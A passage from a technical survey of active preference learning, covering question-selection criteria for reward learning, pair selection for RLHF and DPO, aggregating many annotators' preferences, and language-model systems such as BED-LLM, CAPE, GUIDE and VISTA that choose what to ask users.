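Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that two identical trajectories also reach this maximum. The person can only pick one at random, so every θ loses exactly half of its probability, and after rescaling the learner believes what it believed before. By this measure, a pair of identical trajectories even beats a useful question whose answers are slightly unbalanced:

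| Pair shown | Learner's prediction | Average volume removed | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | 50 to 50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Different trajectories, no errors | 60 to 40 | 0.48 | 0.97 bits |
| Different trajectories, no errors | 50 to 50 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

Volume removal had still worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the search for the best pair has many local optima, so a program usually settles on another pair before it reaches one with two identical options. But it can easily settle on a pair whose options are nearly identical. In their example, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Asking a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, but nobody could see the difference.

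### Questions that people can answer

Maximising the mutual information between the answer and θ avoids this problem, because it subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner already knew θ. Suppose a person's liking for a speed falls by one unit for each metre per second it differs from their ideal. Under the logistic model, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 m/s yields about 0.007 bits, while comparing 2.5 with 7.5 m/s yields 0.74 bits. Volume removal scores both questions equally. It gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, which has the lowest possible mutual information. Bıyık and colleagues also showed that the two criteria take about the same amount of computation.

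They added an "about equal" answer for people who see little difference. With a threshold δ, the probabilities become

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+R(B)-R(A)}},\qquad P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B),$$

and P(B) has the same form as P(A). If δ is 1, a person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the rewards are the same and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. In simulations, this option reduced the number of wrong answers under both criteria. It also lets the learner recognise indifference, which the hearing-aid agent of Ignatenko and colleagues misread as a win for the newer setting.

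Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule scores each question by subtracting a penalty from its expected information gain, and ends the session when no question has a positive score. A designer has to decide how many bits justify a minute of someone's time. But unlike the average that the hearing-aid agent used, this score doesn't fall merely because the session has run long.

To test the questions on people, the researchers had 15 participants compare trajectories of a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 compare movements of a real Fetch robot. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by mutual information, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly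 more pairs that participants could not tell apart. At the end of each simulated task, participants saw the best trajectory under each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from mutual information (p < 0.05).

The study compared mutual-information questions with volume removal, not with random questions. In the simulations, mutual-information questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones, though this measures how easy the questions were, not how much the learner gained from them. Before the study, participants also ranked features such as speed, to encourage consistent answers. The ranking may have helped some of them form the preference that the robot then learned.

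*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, so that the reward could depend on the features in more complicated ways. Its simulations and user study suggest that robots can also learn such functions efficiently from comparisons.

### Learning only what changes behaviour

A robot can ask questions about details that will never affect what it does. In 2020, Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed looking for two plausible reward functions where acting on the wrong one would give a much worse result, and showing the person the best trajectory for each. Their learner found the best trajectory faster than one that maximised mutual information. As in Viappiani and Boutilier's recommendation sets, each option is a good one for somebody. But the method requires a program that can find the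 best trajectory for any reward function, which is often a hard problem in itself.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand, and the learner picks the question

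$$q^*=\arg\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'\mid y,q}\big[f(R_\theta,R_{\theta'})\big].$$

Here θ and θ′ are two independent draws from the posterior after answer y. A good question leaves the learner with candidate reward functions that lead to similar behavior, even if their weights differ.

Suppose a robot does not know whether its owner prefers fast or slow movement, or whether the owner wants it to cross ice or go around. All four combinations are equally likely and the owner makes no errors, so a question about either preference yields one bit. If the robot will only work indoors, the designer can set f to 1 when two reward functions lead to the same indoor behaviour and to 0 otherwise. Two reward functions drawn at random from those still possible agree half of the time before any question, always after the question about speed, and still half of the time after the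 question about ice, so the robot asks about speed.

This approach is useful when people judge behaviour in one setting and the machine then works in another. In one simulation, the learner asked about the movements of one make of robot arm feeding a patient, but a different make would do the feeding. In a second simulation, it learned what makes a good comment from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and the researchers tested it on a philosophy forum. In both, learners that took the new setting into account learned more from the same number of questions than the learner that maximised mutual information about θ. Ellis and colleagues report gains of up to 85%. Simulated users gave all the answers, and about 95% of their choices agreed with their reward function.

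### Reward functions with thousands of parameters

Modern reward functions are usually neural networks, whose parameters have no simple meaning. To calculate mutual information, a learner needs samples from its posterior over all of these parameters, and those samples are hard to obtain. The usual workaround is to train several networks separately, called an ensemble, and use their disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty.

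Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, confine the uncertainty to a small part of the network's parameter space. They first train the network briefly and record how its parameters θ move. From the main directions of movement they build a matrix A, and they then let the parameters vary only as

$$\theta = Az+\theta_* ,$$

where θ_* is where the brief training ended and z has only 200 components. The learner keeps a normal distribution over z. It updates this distribution after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation that treats a curved relationship as straight near the current estimate. The filter needs each answer only once, while the other methods retrain on all earlier answers. In the experiments, it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble.

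The researchers compared five learners, each with a different way of representing uncertainty, on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. Each learner asked 60 questions. Expected information gain was the only selection rule with which all five did at least as well as with random questions. When the learners picked the pair with the least predictable answer, or the pair on which the sampled networks disagreed most, at least one did worse than with random questions. The new method was among the best even with random questions, so good inference explains part of its success, as it did in the experiments of Canal and colleagues.

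When Zhou and Biyik trained control policies on the learned reward functions, the policies performed similarly for all the methods that chose their questions, and did as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true rewards. Better predictions of people's choices therefore did not necessarily lead to better behaviour. For these tasks, 60 chosen questions seem to have been enough, whichever method represented the uncertainty.

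### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of language models use comparisons on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see a prompt x with two replies and pick the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. Developers then train a reward model r, normally a neural network, to minimise

$$-\sum \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}} ,$$

which is the logistic response model again. If the reward model scores the chosen reply 2 units higher, it has given the annotator's choice a probability of 88%. Finally, they train the language model π to produce replies that score well, by maximising

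$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term, scaled by λ, penalizes the language model for moving away from the original model π_ref. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards strange replies that the reward model overrates.

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of a reply, where β is a constant. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one.

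Most collections of comparisons follow a fixed recipe. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, criticise these recipes for treating every prompt alike, however uncertain the quality of the replies. Some recipes pair two random replies. In the widely used UltraFeedback dataset, a judge scores four replies, and the best is paired with one of the others. Another recipe pairs a large model's reply with a small model's and assumes the large model's is better. Many of the resulting comparisons are so easy that the reward model learns nothing from them.

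Developers have practical reasons to choose pairs at random. Annotators take time to answer, so developers send out questions in large batches instead of waiting for each answer before choosing the next question. They also have no ready way to measure a large reward model's uncertainty. Random pairs take no effort to choose, and they cover the prompts evenly.

### Which replies to compare

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) addresses how to choose which pairs to compare. It starts from a list of prompts with two replies each, and the goal is to predict which reply people prefer in every pair. Let z be the difference between the features of the two replies, so that the difference in reward is θ·z. The learner has an estimate of this difference in reward, with a margin of error D(z).

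Many earlier methods borrowed criteria from the classical theory of experimental design. D-optimal design shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty about θ, and G-optimal design shrinks the largest margin of error for any pair. Neither considers whether the learner already knows which reply is better. Suppose that the estimated difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the learner can already predict the choice. Zhao and Jun therefore ask about the pair with the highest value of

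$$D(z)-|\hat\theta\cdot z| ,$$

where θ̂ is the current estimate. This score is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so the learner asks about the second.

In theory, the new rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal method. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, with a reward difference of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels, because it samples all pairs almost equally often. The new rule needs 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm and prove that, if the reward differences are not too large, the main term in its label count is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

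They tested the simple rule on Anthropic's published human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. A small language model, Gemma 2, turned the replies into features, and the learner fitted only a weighted sum of these features, in batches of 50 labels. Averaged over 50 runs, the learner predicted people's choices more accurately with this rule than with random selection or four other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little. Always asking about the pair with the smallest estimated difference started slowly but eventually caught up.

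In a more practical test, the learned reward models picked the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. The new rule did better than all five alternatives according to both of the larger reward models used as judges. But its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The experiment used a frozen language model with a simple reward function on top, so it does not show how much the rule would help when developers train the whole network.

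Trying to predict every pair correctly also wastes questions on pairs with nearly equal rewards. When two replies differ by 0.1 units of reward, people pick the better one only 52.5% of the time, so it takes about 1,100 independent answers for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right. A wrong prediction about this pair would lose only 0.1 units, so a learner that measured the value of information would select other pairs.

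Melikidze and colleagues took almost the opposite approach and looked for pairs of replies with a large difference in quality. Each of 30 open language models from 12 families writes a reply to every prompt, and an ensemble estimates the reward of each reply with a margin of error. One of the two new selection rules picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in reward. If three replies have estimated rewards of 2.0 ± 0.5, 1.0 ± 0.5 and 0.2 ± 1.5, the largest plausible difference is between the first and the third, at 2.5 − (−1.3) = 3.8. The other rule randomly draws plausible rewards from the ensemble and pairs a reply with the highest reward in one draw with a reply with the lowest reward in another.

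With these rules, models trained on as little as one sixth of the labelled data matched or outperformed models trained on data from fixed recipes. The rules also beat three established methods, including one that picked the pair with the most uncertain outcome. This held for both reward models and language models trained on the comparisons.

Expected information gain would often favour different pairs, because a learner can usually predict the answer when the expected difference is large. The rules do respond to uncertainty, since a reply with a wide margin of error can produce a large plausible difference. But a comparison in DPO is also a training example for the language model, and a good reply next to a clearly worse one may be a better example than two similar replies. The best comparisons for training a model may therefore not be the most informative ones about θ.

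A large language model provided the labels in this experiment in place of human annotators. The method saves only on labels, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. It is worthwhile when an expert's judgment costs much more than computer time.

### When random pairs did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from selection in online DPO, where a language model writes new replies during training and learns from comparisons between them. Their method first selected the prompts on which the model's replies were most uncertain, then, among those, the pairs of replies with the largest difference in DPO's reward. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters and used several AI judges as annotators.

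Training on selected pairs did not consistently work better than training on random pairs, as measured by how often a judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's. In some settings, random pairs did better. Selection also made each round of training take about 20 times as long.

The exception was Gemma-2B, a small model whose general abilities sometimes collapsed during training for harmlessness. With one judge, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 9.55 points with random pairs and rose by 0.06 with selected ones. The results with random pairs had a standard deviation of 15.90 across runs, so a few very bad runs probably caused most of the difference. Selection protected this model against collapse but did not make it learn faster.

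The judge mattered more than the choice of pairs, because selecting comparisons cannot correct a judge that rewards the wrong things. With a weak reward model as judge, trained models could win more than 90% of its comparisons while their benchmark scores fell by over 10 points.

Oh and colleagues think that modern models have already learned so much that they need little steering, and that the models' own replies vary enough for random pairs to work. The source of the replies may also explain the contrast with Melikidze and colleagues, whose method could choose among replies from 30 models of very different quality. When all the replies come from one model, few pairs may differ greatly. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which did not maximise mutual information, and only models far smaller than today's leading ones.

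### One reward model for many people

A robot that asks one person 15 questions estimates that person's θ. In RLHF, developers fit one reward model to answers that may each come from a different annotator. The formula is the same, but in RLHF it treats disagreement between people as noise, and the fitted rewards may not match any one person's preferences, as in the roast pork test.

Suppose that 60% of users prefer a short reply to a long one by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer the long one by 10 units. If every user picks the reply they prefer, the short reply wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 units. But the long reply is better by 3.4 units on average. The comparisons show how many users prefer each reply, but not how strongly.

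Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell identified the rule behind such results in 2023. When annotators differ in ways the model leaves out, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, the voting-theory term for an option's average chance of beating another option. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Reply B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. If all three pairs come up equally often, the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that people choose B over A about 58% of the time, although only 40% do.

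With a mixed group, the choice of questions can reverse this ranking. A learner that avoids uninformative questions would soon stop comparing B with C, because everyone gives the same answer. If it had only the comparisons of A with B and A with C, the fitted model would rank A first. This would not happen with a single person who fits the logistic model, because the choice of questions would then change how quickly the learner finds θ but not which θ it finds.

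In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) worked out how many answers per person a developer needs to learn about a whole population. In their model, each person has a θ of length 1, so people differ in what they care about but not in how much they care overall. The developer can ask about any direction of difference between two replies. One comparison per person is then enough to find the average θ, and so the reply with the highest average utility. For example, the developer can ask about random directions and add up the differences between the chosen and rejected replies. With enough people, the sum points in the direction of the average θ.

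A single answer per person cannot reveal how much people differ. Suppose that in one population, half want long replies and half want short ones, and nobody cares about tone. In another, half want a formal tone and half a casual one, and nobody cares about length. If each person answers one question, every question splits both populations evenly. But if each person answers two questions about length, on different topics, their two answers will agree in the first population and be unrelated in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of preferences, given enough people. One comparison per person is also enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

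A developer who knows the distribution can consider fairness. Suppose one reply is worth 6 to everybody, and another is worth 10 to 70% of people and 0 to the rest. The second has the higher average, 7, but its standard deviation is 4.6. If the developer subtracts half the standard deviation from the average, the second reply scores 4.7 and the first still scores 6.

Datasets of comparisons usually do not record which annotator gave which answer, so researchers cannot tell which answers came from the same person. Adding an anonymous annotator identifier to each answer would take very little effort and would help show whether annotators answer consistently enough to have a preference at all.

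Methods that choose questions for one person can fail on pooled answers. When Zhou and Biyik tried their five methods on labels from crowd workers, none predicted the labels well. The researchers attribute this to the workers' differing preferences, since their method assumes a posterior with a single peak. Careless answers could also have contributed.

### Fitting one person's reward model

Training a separate reward model for every user would take far more answers than anyone would give. A practical solution is to build all the personal reward models from the same parts:

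$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\varphi_k(x,y).$$

The components φₖ might measure qualities such as brevity, warmth or technical detail, though components that a network learns from data may not match any quality we have a name for. Developers fit the components to many people's answers, and they need to know which answers came from the same person. For a new user i, only the K weights wᵢₖ are unknown.

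This makes the problem about as small as tuning a hearing aid. With five components, finding each weight to within a quarter of its range takes 10 bits of information. Getting those bits requires at least 19 comparisons if 10% of the user's answers are wrong, and at least 36 if 20% are wrong. These figures assume that all combinations of weights are equally likely, so a good prior can reduce them considerably.

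The distribution that Ge and colleagues show how to identify would make a suitable prior. In the population that disagrees only about length, a developer who knows the distribution can skip all questions about tone. A developer who knew only the population's average θ would have no reason to ask about length in particular. If users answer correctly nine times in ten, one answer about length raises the probability that a user wants short replies from 50% to 90%, and a second matching answer raises it to 99%.

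Like the map of foods, shared components cannot represent a preference about something they do not measure, such as a user's wish never to read about dieting. The user could probably state that wish in one sentence if the system provided a way to do so.

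## 2023 to 2026: language models that choose what to ask

A user who never wants to read about dieting can tell a language model so in one sentence. A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, but a statement that only one user in a thousand would make provides about ten bits, as much as ten perfect comparisons. The user can also raise something the designers didn't think to ask about.

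Language models also start with a lot of knowledge about people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two users who ask how to treat lower back pain without saying who they are or what kind of answer they want. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols, and the other is a patient who wants simple advice. A model that finds out which of them is asking can guess many of that user's other preferences.

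Free text is hard to use in Bayes' rule, because the learner needs the probability that a person with a given θ would say exactly those words. Omissions are also hard to interpret, since someone who doesn't mention dieting may enjoy reading about it or may not have thought of it. Researchers have dealt with these problems by limiting people to a few answers, or by having a language model translate what they write into a simpler form.

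### Early studies with people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted, a method they called generative elicitation. The topics were which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. Of the 388 participants, some answered the model's questions, while others wrote their own instructions or labelled examples. The model then used these responses to predict each person's decisions in new cases.

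The interviews were often more informative than the instructions or labels. Participants also said that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of. This is useful if those considerations already mattered to them, but a question can also suggest a consideration that then shapes the answer, as happened to the students who analysed their reasons for liking a jam.

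GPT-4 chose these questions by following a prompt, without measuring its uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added that measurement. In its system, OPEN, a language model lists features that might matter to the person, and a standard utility model gives each feature a weight. OPEN then picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and the language model puts it into words. In user studies, OPEN did better than both language models alone and Bayesian methods without language, but it can only learn preferences about the features on its list.

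### How BED-LLM picks a question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) dropped the list in *BED-LLM*. In their film task, θ is a "persona", a paragraph about someone's taste in films.

The program works with a small sample of personas because there are too many possible ones to consider them all. Before each question, the language model writes a batch of varied personas that fit the conversation so far. The model then predicts how each persona would have answered the earlier questions, and the program discards a persona if the model gives any of the user's actual answers a probability below 20%. Personas from earlier rounds stay in the sample unless the latest answer rules them out, and all remaining personas are weighted equally.

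The model then proposes eight multiple-choice questions, each with four options and "none of the above". It predicts every persona's answer to every question, and the program reads the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to E. Choudhury and colleagues restrict the answers to letters because a language model's probabilities are a reasonable measure of its uncertainty for a few letters but not for long texts, partly because many different texts can mean the same thing.

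With N personas θ₁ to θ_N, the estimated information gain of a question q is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)\approx H\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(y\mid\theta_n,q)\right)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\big(P(y\mid\theta_n,q)\big).$$

This is the second form of Lindley's measure, with an average over personas in place of the full distribution.

Suppose there are five personas. If each persona is equally likely to pick any of four ice-cream flavours, a question about ice cream scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If two personas would certainly watch a thriller tonight, two a slow drama and one a comedy, a question about what to watch scores 1.52 − 0 = 1.52 bits. Several earlier systems left out the second term of the formula and would have asked about ice cream. Including it requires no further calls to the language model, because both terms use the same predictions.

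BED-LLM updates its sample of personas more crudely than Bayes' rule would. If one persona gave each of a user's five answers a probability of 95% and another gave each only 25%, Bayes' rule would favour the first by almost 800 to one, but BED-LLM keeps both with equal weight. It also has trouble representing indifference. A persona with no view on a question would give each of the five possible answers about 20%, which is right at the threshold for keeping a persona, so the program may discard it whatever the user says.

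### Stated and updated beliefs

A simpler method is to put the conversation in the prompt and ask the language model what the user likes. Choudhury and colleagues found that models often proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer.

A single model can therefore give two incompatible probabilities for the same fact about a user. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that the user is a horror fan. It also predicts that 90% of horror fans, and 20% of other people, would say they enjoy being frightened. If the user says so, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 66%. But if the program adds the answer to the prompt and asks again, the model might give 95%. The two results would have to agree in an ordinary probability model, but a language model produces each number separately, without a constraint that keeps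 them consistent.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest two reasons why models update badly from a conversation. First, well-chosen questions each cover something different, so the model has to combine many unrelated facts. Second, much of the time when models seem to learn from examples in a prompt, they may be recognizing a task from training, which does not help with one user's tastes.

They therefore use the model to predict answers from a persona, but don't trust it to state how likely a persona is after an answer. They compared the two approaches in the game of 20 Questions, where one language model questioned another to identify a celebrity. The version that relied on the model's stated probabilities did clearly worse than BED-LLM, and worse than simply choosing the question whose answer was hardest to predict. On a set of animals, it took over 41 hours, while BED-LLM took two and a half.

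### Celebrities and films

In games of 20 Questions with GPT-4o as the questioner, simple prompting identified 45% of celebrities. Choosing the question whose answer was least predictable raised this to 64%, and the full BED-LLM method raised it to 86%. Across models and subjects, BED-LLM beat simple prompting by an average of 37 percentage points.

To test preference elicitation, Choudhury and colleagues simulated 200 users, each based on a real person's film ratings from a public dataset. OpenAI's o3 turned each person's ratings into a persona, and a second language model answered five questions as that persona. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5.

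By the third question, BED-LLM's recommendations had higher ratings than those of the other methods, with every model tested. The differences were smaller than in 20 Questions, and choosing the question with the least predictable answer was on average no better than simple prompting. When Qwen2.5-72B asked the questions and GPT-4o-mini played the user, BED-LLM still did well, while simple prompting did worse than before.

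One would expect a smaller benefit for film preferences, because someone may have no definite preference between clever films and moving ones, whereas whether a celebrity is European has a definite answer. Five questions with five options each can also provide at most 11.6 bits, so most of what the program concludes about a person's taste must come from the language model's prior knowledge. The film ratings came from real people, but o3 judged the recommendations after reading a summary of those ratings. A stronger test would have checked the recommendations against the same people's ratings of other films, withheld from o3.

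### Four designs from 2026

Later systems make different parts of the problem explicit. Bose and colleagues use a fixed list of preferences and learn how they correlate. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) also gives each preference a weight but lets the list grow during the conversation. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) chooses the questions whose answers best predict a person's answers to other questions. Hartmann and colleagues train the language model itself to ask informative questions.

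| Design | Who answered | Questions | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users who differed in how they liked things explained | 5 | A language model trained by reinforcement learning | 80.8% of the possible improvement, against 68.5% |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Five simulated investors, 50 runs each | Up to 15 | OPEN and another Bayesian method, PEBOL | Over 90% less regret after five questions |
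| Xu and colleagues | 848 real people, through their recorded survey answers | 8.1 on average | A standard adaptive questionnaire | 93.5% of the benefit of a full questionnaire, against at most 42.2% |
| Hartmann and colleagues | A language model thinking of an animal or plant | Up to 20 | The same small model without the training | More than twice the success rate |

The results are not comparable with one another, because each team measured something different.

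### Preferences that go together

Bose and colleagues' system, CAPE, has 15 criteria for each task, such as humour, storytelling or formal definitions. Users say how much they want each one or that they don't mind. CAPE learns from the complete profiles of earlier users how the criteria are related. In the simplest version, it predicts the user's rating v of criterion c as

$$v_c=\beta_c^{T}z+\varepsilon,$$

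where z encodes the answers so far, β_c contains weights learned from earlier users, and ε is random error. Each answer therefore changes the predictions for all the other criteria. If a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, CAPE next asks about formal definitions. If the user wants a conversational tone, it asks about humour.

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on questions about medicine, mathematics, common sense and social situations. Each simulated user cared about only two to four criteria. GPT-4.1 wrote a response based on the predicted preferences and also judged how well it suited the user. A score of 0 means the response was no better than one written without any information about the user, and 100 means it was as good as one based on the user's full profile.

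CAPE, with about 12,000 parameters, outperformed an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. On the mathematics problems, the larger model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. It was rewarded only at the end of each conversation, which gave little information about which questions had helped.

Assigning every user the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, scored an average of 75.5 across the four subjects. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored seven points lower, and CAPE, with its five questions, scored about five points higher. The choice of questions mattered less than the model of how preferences are related. Starting from the population average, five adaptive questions closed 24% of the remaining gap, and five random ones closed 21%. Without the learned relationships between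 preferences, questions hardly helped.

This kind of system works best for people whose preferences follow common patterns. To have enough data, Bose and colleagues excluded criteria that fewer than three users cared about. Their test therefore does not show how CAPE would perform for someone with a very unusual wish.

### Weights, rules and free text

GUIDE accepts several kinds of answer and combines them in one posterior. It represents an investor by weights on dimensions such as risk tolerance, and keeps 200 samples of their possible values. It can ask the investor to choose between two portfolios, ask which of two dimensions matters more, or ask about firm rules, such as refusing to own tobacco shares at any level of return. A weighted sum expresses such rules badly, so GUIDE can remove portfolios that break them.

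When an investor writes something like "I love volatility", a language model scores the sentence on every dimension. GUIDE uses these scores to adjust the probabilities, but it limits the adjustment so that one enthusiastic remark cannot determine the probabilities by itself. If the sentence mentions something no dimension covers, GUIDE can propose a new dimension.

GUIDE's prior comes from a national survey of investors. A program finds patterns in the survey, such as a tendency for cryptocurrency owners to accept more risk, and a developer approves, edits or rejects each pattern. OPEN instead relies on a language model to propose the relevant features, and Tiwari and colleagues object that these may not predict real decisions.

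In their test, each method recommended one of 75 portfolios after every answer. Regret was the difference in utility between that portfolio and the best one for the simulated investor. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for OPEN and 0.65 for PEBOL. GUIDE's average fell to 0.04 after five questions.

Part of this advantage may come from GUIDE's use of Claude Opus 4.7, since OPEN and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors' utility functions were also weighted sums of features, much as GUIDE assumes. Comparing versions of GUIDE is fairer. Without the survey-based prior and the search for new dimensions, regret after one question was above 0.44, so these two parts clearly helped.

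Asking varied types of questions helped in the first few rounds, but for two of the five investors, regret later rose again, and a version that asked only for comparisons ended with better recommendations. Tiwari and colleagues think that late in the conversation, an unusual type of question can look informative but disturb a posterior that was already accurate. GUIDE had less of an advantage over current language models that asked their own questions. It reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for two investors and performed about as well for the other three.

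### Predicting answers instead of describing a person

VISTA represents a person by 32 numbers that have no predefined meaning. A neural network estimates these numbers from the person's survey answers, along with how uncertain each one is. Learning all 32 precisely would waste questions, because some may have little to do with what the system needs to predict. VISTA therefore scores a question q by how much its answer y_q would reveal about the answers y_t to a set of target questions:

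$$\mathrm{EPIG}(q)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} I(y_q;y_t).$$

Here T is the set of target questions and I is mutual information. The name stands for expected predictive information gain. VISTA ignores differences between people that do not affect its task, like the robot that asked about speed because it would never have to cross ice.

Xu and colleagues tested this on British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust in science. VISTA chose questions from a pool of 131, looked up the person's recorded answers, and used them to steer a language model that predicted the person's other answers. One question provided 43.5% of the benefit of knowing the full set of answers, and two provided 70.1%. The standard adaptive questionnaire never provided more than 40.8% with a fixed number of questions, because it places everyone on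 a single scale and people's values vary along more than one.

The full benefit was probably small, though. VISTA's predictions were 1.65 percentage points more accurate than those of the standard method at its best stopping threshold, a gap equal to about half of the full benefit. If both methods' percentages refer to the same total, the complete questionnaire improved accuracy by only about three points. On a second survey, VISTA obtained 62.5% of the benefit with about eight of 33 questions, which was not significantly more than the standard method obtained with nearly ten.

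Even so, this is better evidence than the other three designs offer, because real people gave the answers. But they were answering a conventional questionnaire rather than VISTA, and some might have answered differently if VISTA had asked them eight questions in its own order.

### Is a description better than choices?

People can convey a lot in their own words, but a language model may not use their description well. Xu and colleagues compared written descriptions with VISTA's numbers on simulated users whose taste in food varied in two ways, spiciness and vegetarianism. One language model received a sentence describing the user's true taste, while VISTA had to infer it from the user's choices. The simulated users still preferred VISTA's text more often, by 4.4 percentage points. When the sentence also included the exact values for spiciness and vegetarianism, the two methods tied.

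A description can also distract the model. Xu and colleagues tested this with the recorded views of 686 Americans. When they put a person's general beliefs about the world in the prompt and asked the model for that person's opinion on a specific subject, it repeated those beliefs in 78% of its texts. With VISTA's numbers in the prompt instead, which came from the same answers, it did so in 0.9%.

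Neither experiment used descriptions that people had written themselves. The sentence about food came from two known numbers, so it could not add anything missing from the choices. A user who writes "I'm allergic to nuts" may tell the system something that thousands of choices about spiciness would not reveal.

### Teaching a model to ask

BED-LLM is slow because it has to write personas and test questions before every turn. Hartmann and colleagues do this work during training instead. Their model plays 20 Questions and receives a reward for each question's expected information gain, calculated in much the same way as in BED-LLM. It also gains 5 points for naming the hidden object and loses 1 point for every question that doesn't name it. These points are necessary because a model rewarded only for collecting information gains little by guessing. At first the model rarely guessed, so the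 researchers trained it on the game's points alone before adding the reward for information.

The training more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on animals and plants left out of the training. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate by only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. The trained models ran 25 to 36 times as fast as BED-LLM and outperformed it in two of four tests. In one test, BED-LLM did worse than the untrained model, which never happened in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments. Hartmann and colleagues used their own version of BED-LLM and smaller models than most of those in the original tests, so BED-LLM may depend on a model that is already good at predicting answers.

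The training helped only slightly on a medical task in which the model questions a patient before choosing a diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and was practically unchanged for the larger one. Hartmann and colleagues did not test the method on preferences. In 20 Questions, one player knows the answer and always replies correctly, so a model trained on the game may learn to rely too heavily on single answers.

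### When to stop asking

Asking questions takes time and can make the response worse. Bose and colleagues report that in a large evaluation, leading language models failed to ask appropriate questions even when told to. In 29% of attempts, asking led to a response that suited the user less well than a generic one.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the decision mathematically. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about, say, an email or a holiday. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, and B is the number of wrong guesses. The user's utility is

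$$U=n-k-B.$$

This formula subtracts as much for each question the user answers as it adds for each preference the assistant gets right. Learning a preference by asking about it therefore brings no net gain by itself, and a question is worthwhile only if the answer also helps the assistant guess other preferences.

Answers help because there are two types of user with opposite tastes, and each user departs from their type on any given preference with probability p. Suppose the two types are equally common and p is 10%. The expected utility is then:

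| Questions asked | 10 preferences | 100 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 84.8 |

One question is best for the small task and three for the large one. An assistant that writes a short email should therefore ask fewer questions than one that plans a long holiday, even if both are equally uncertain about the user's type.

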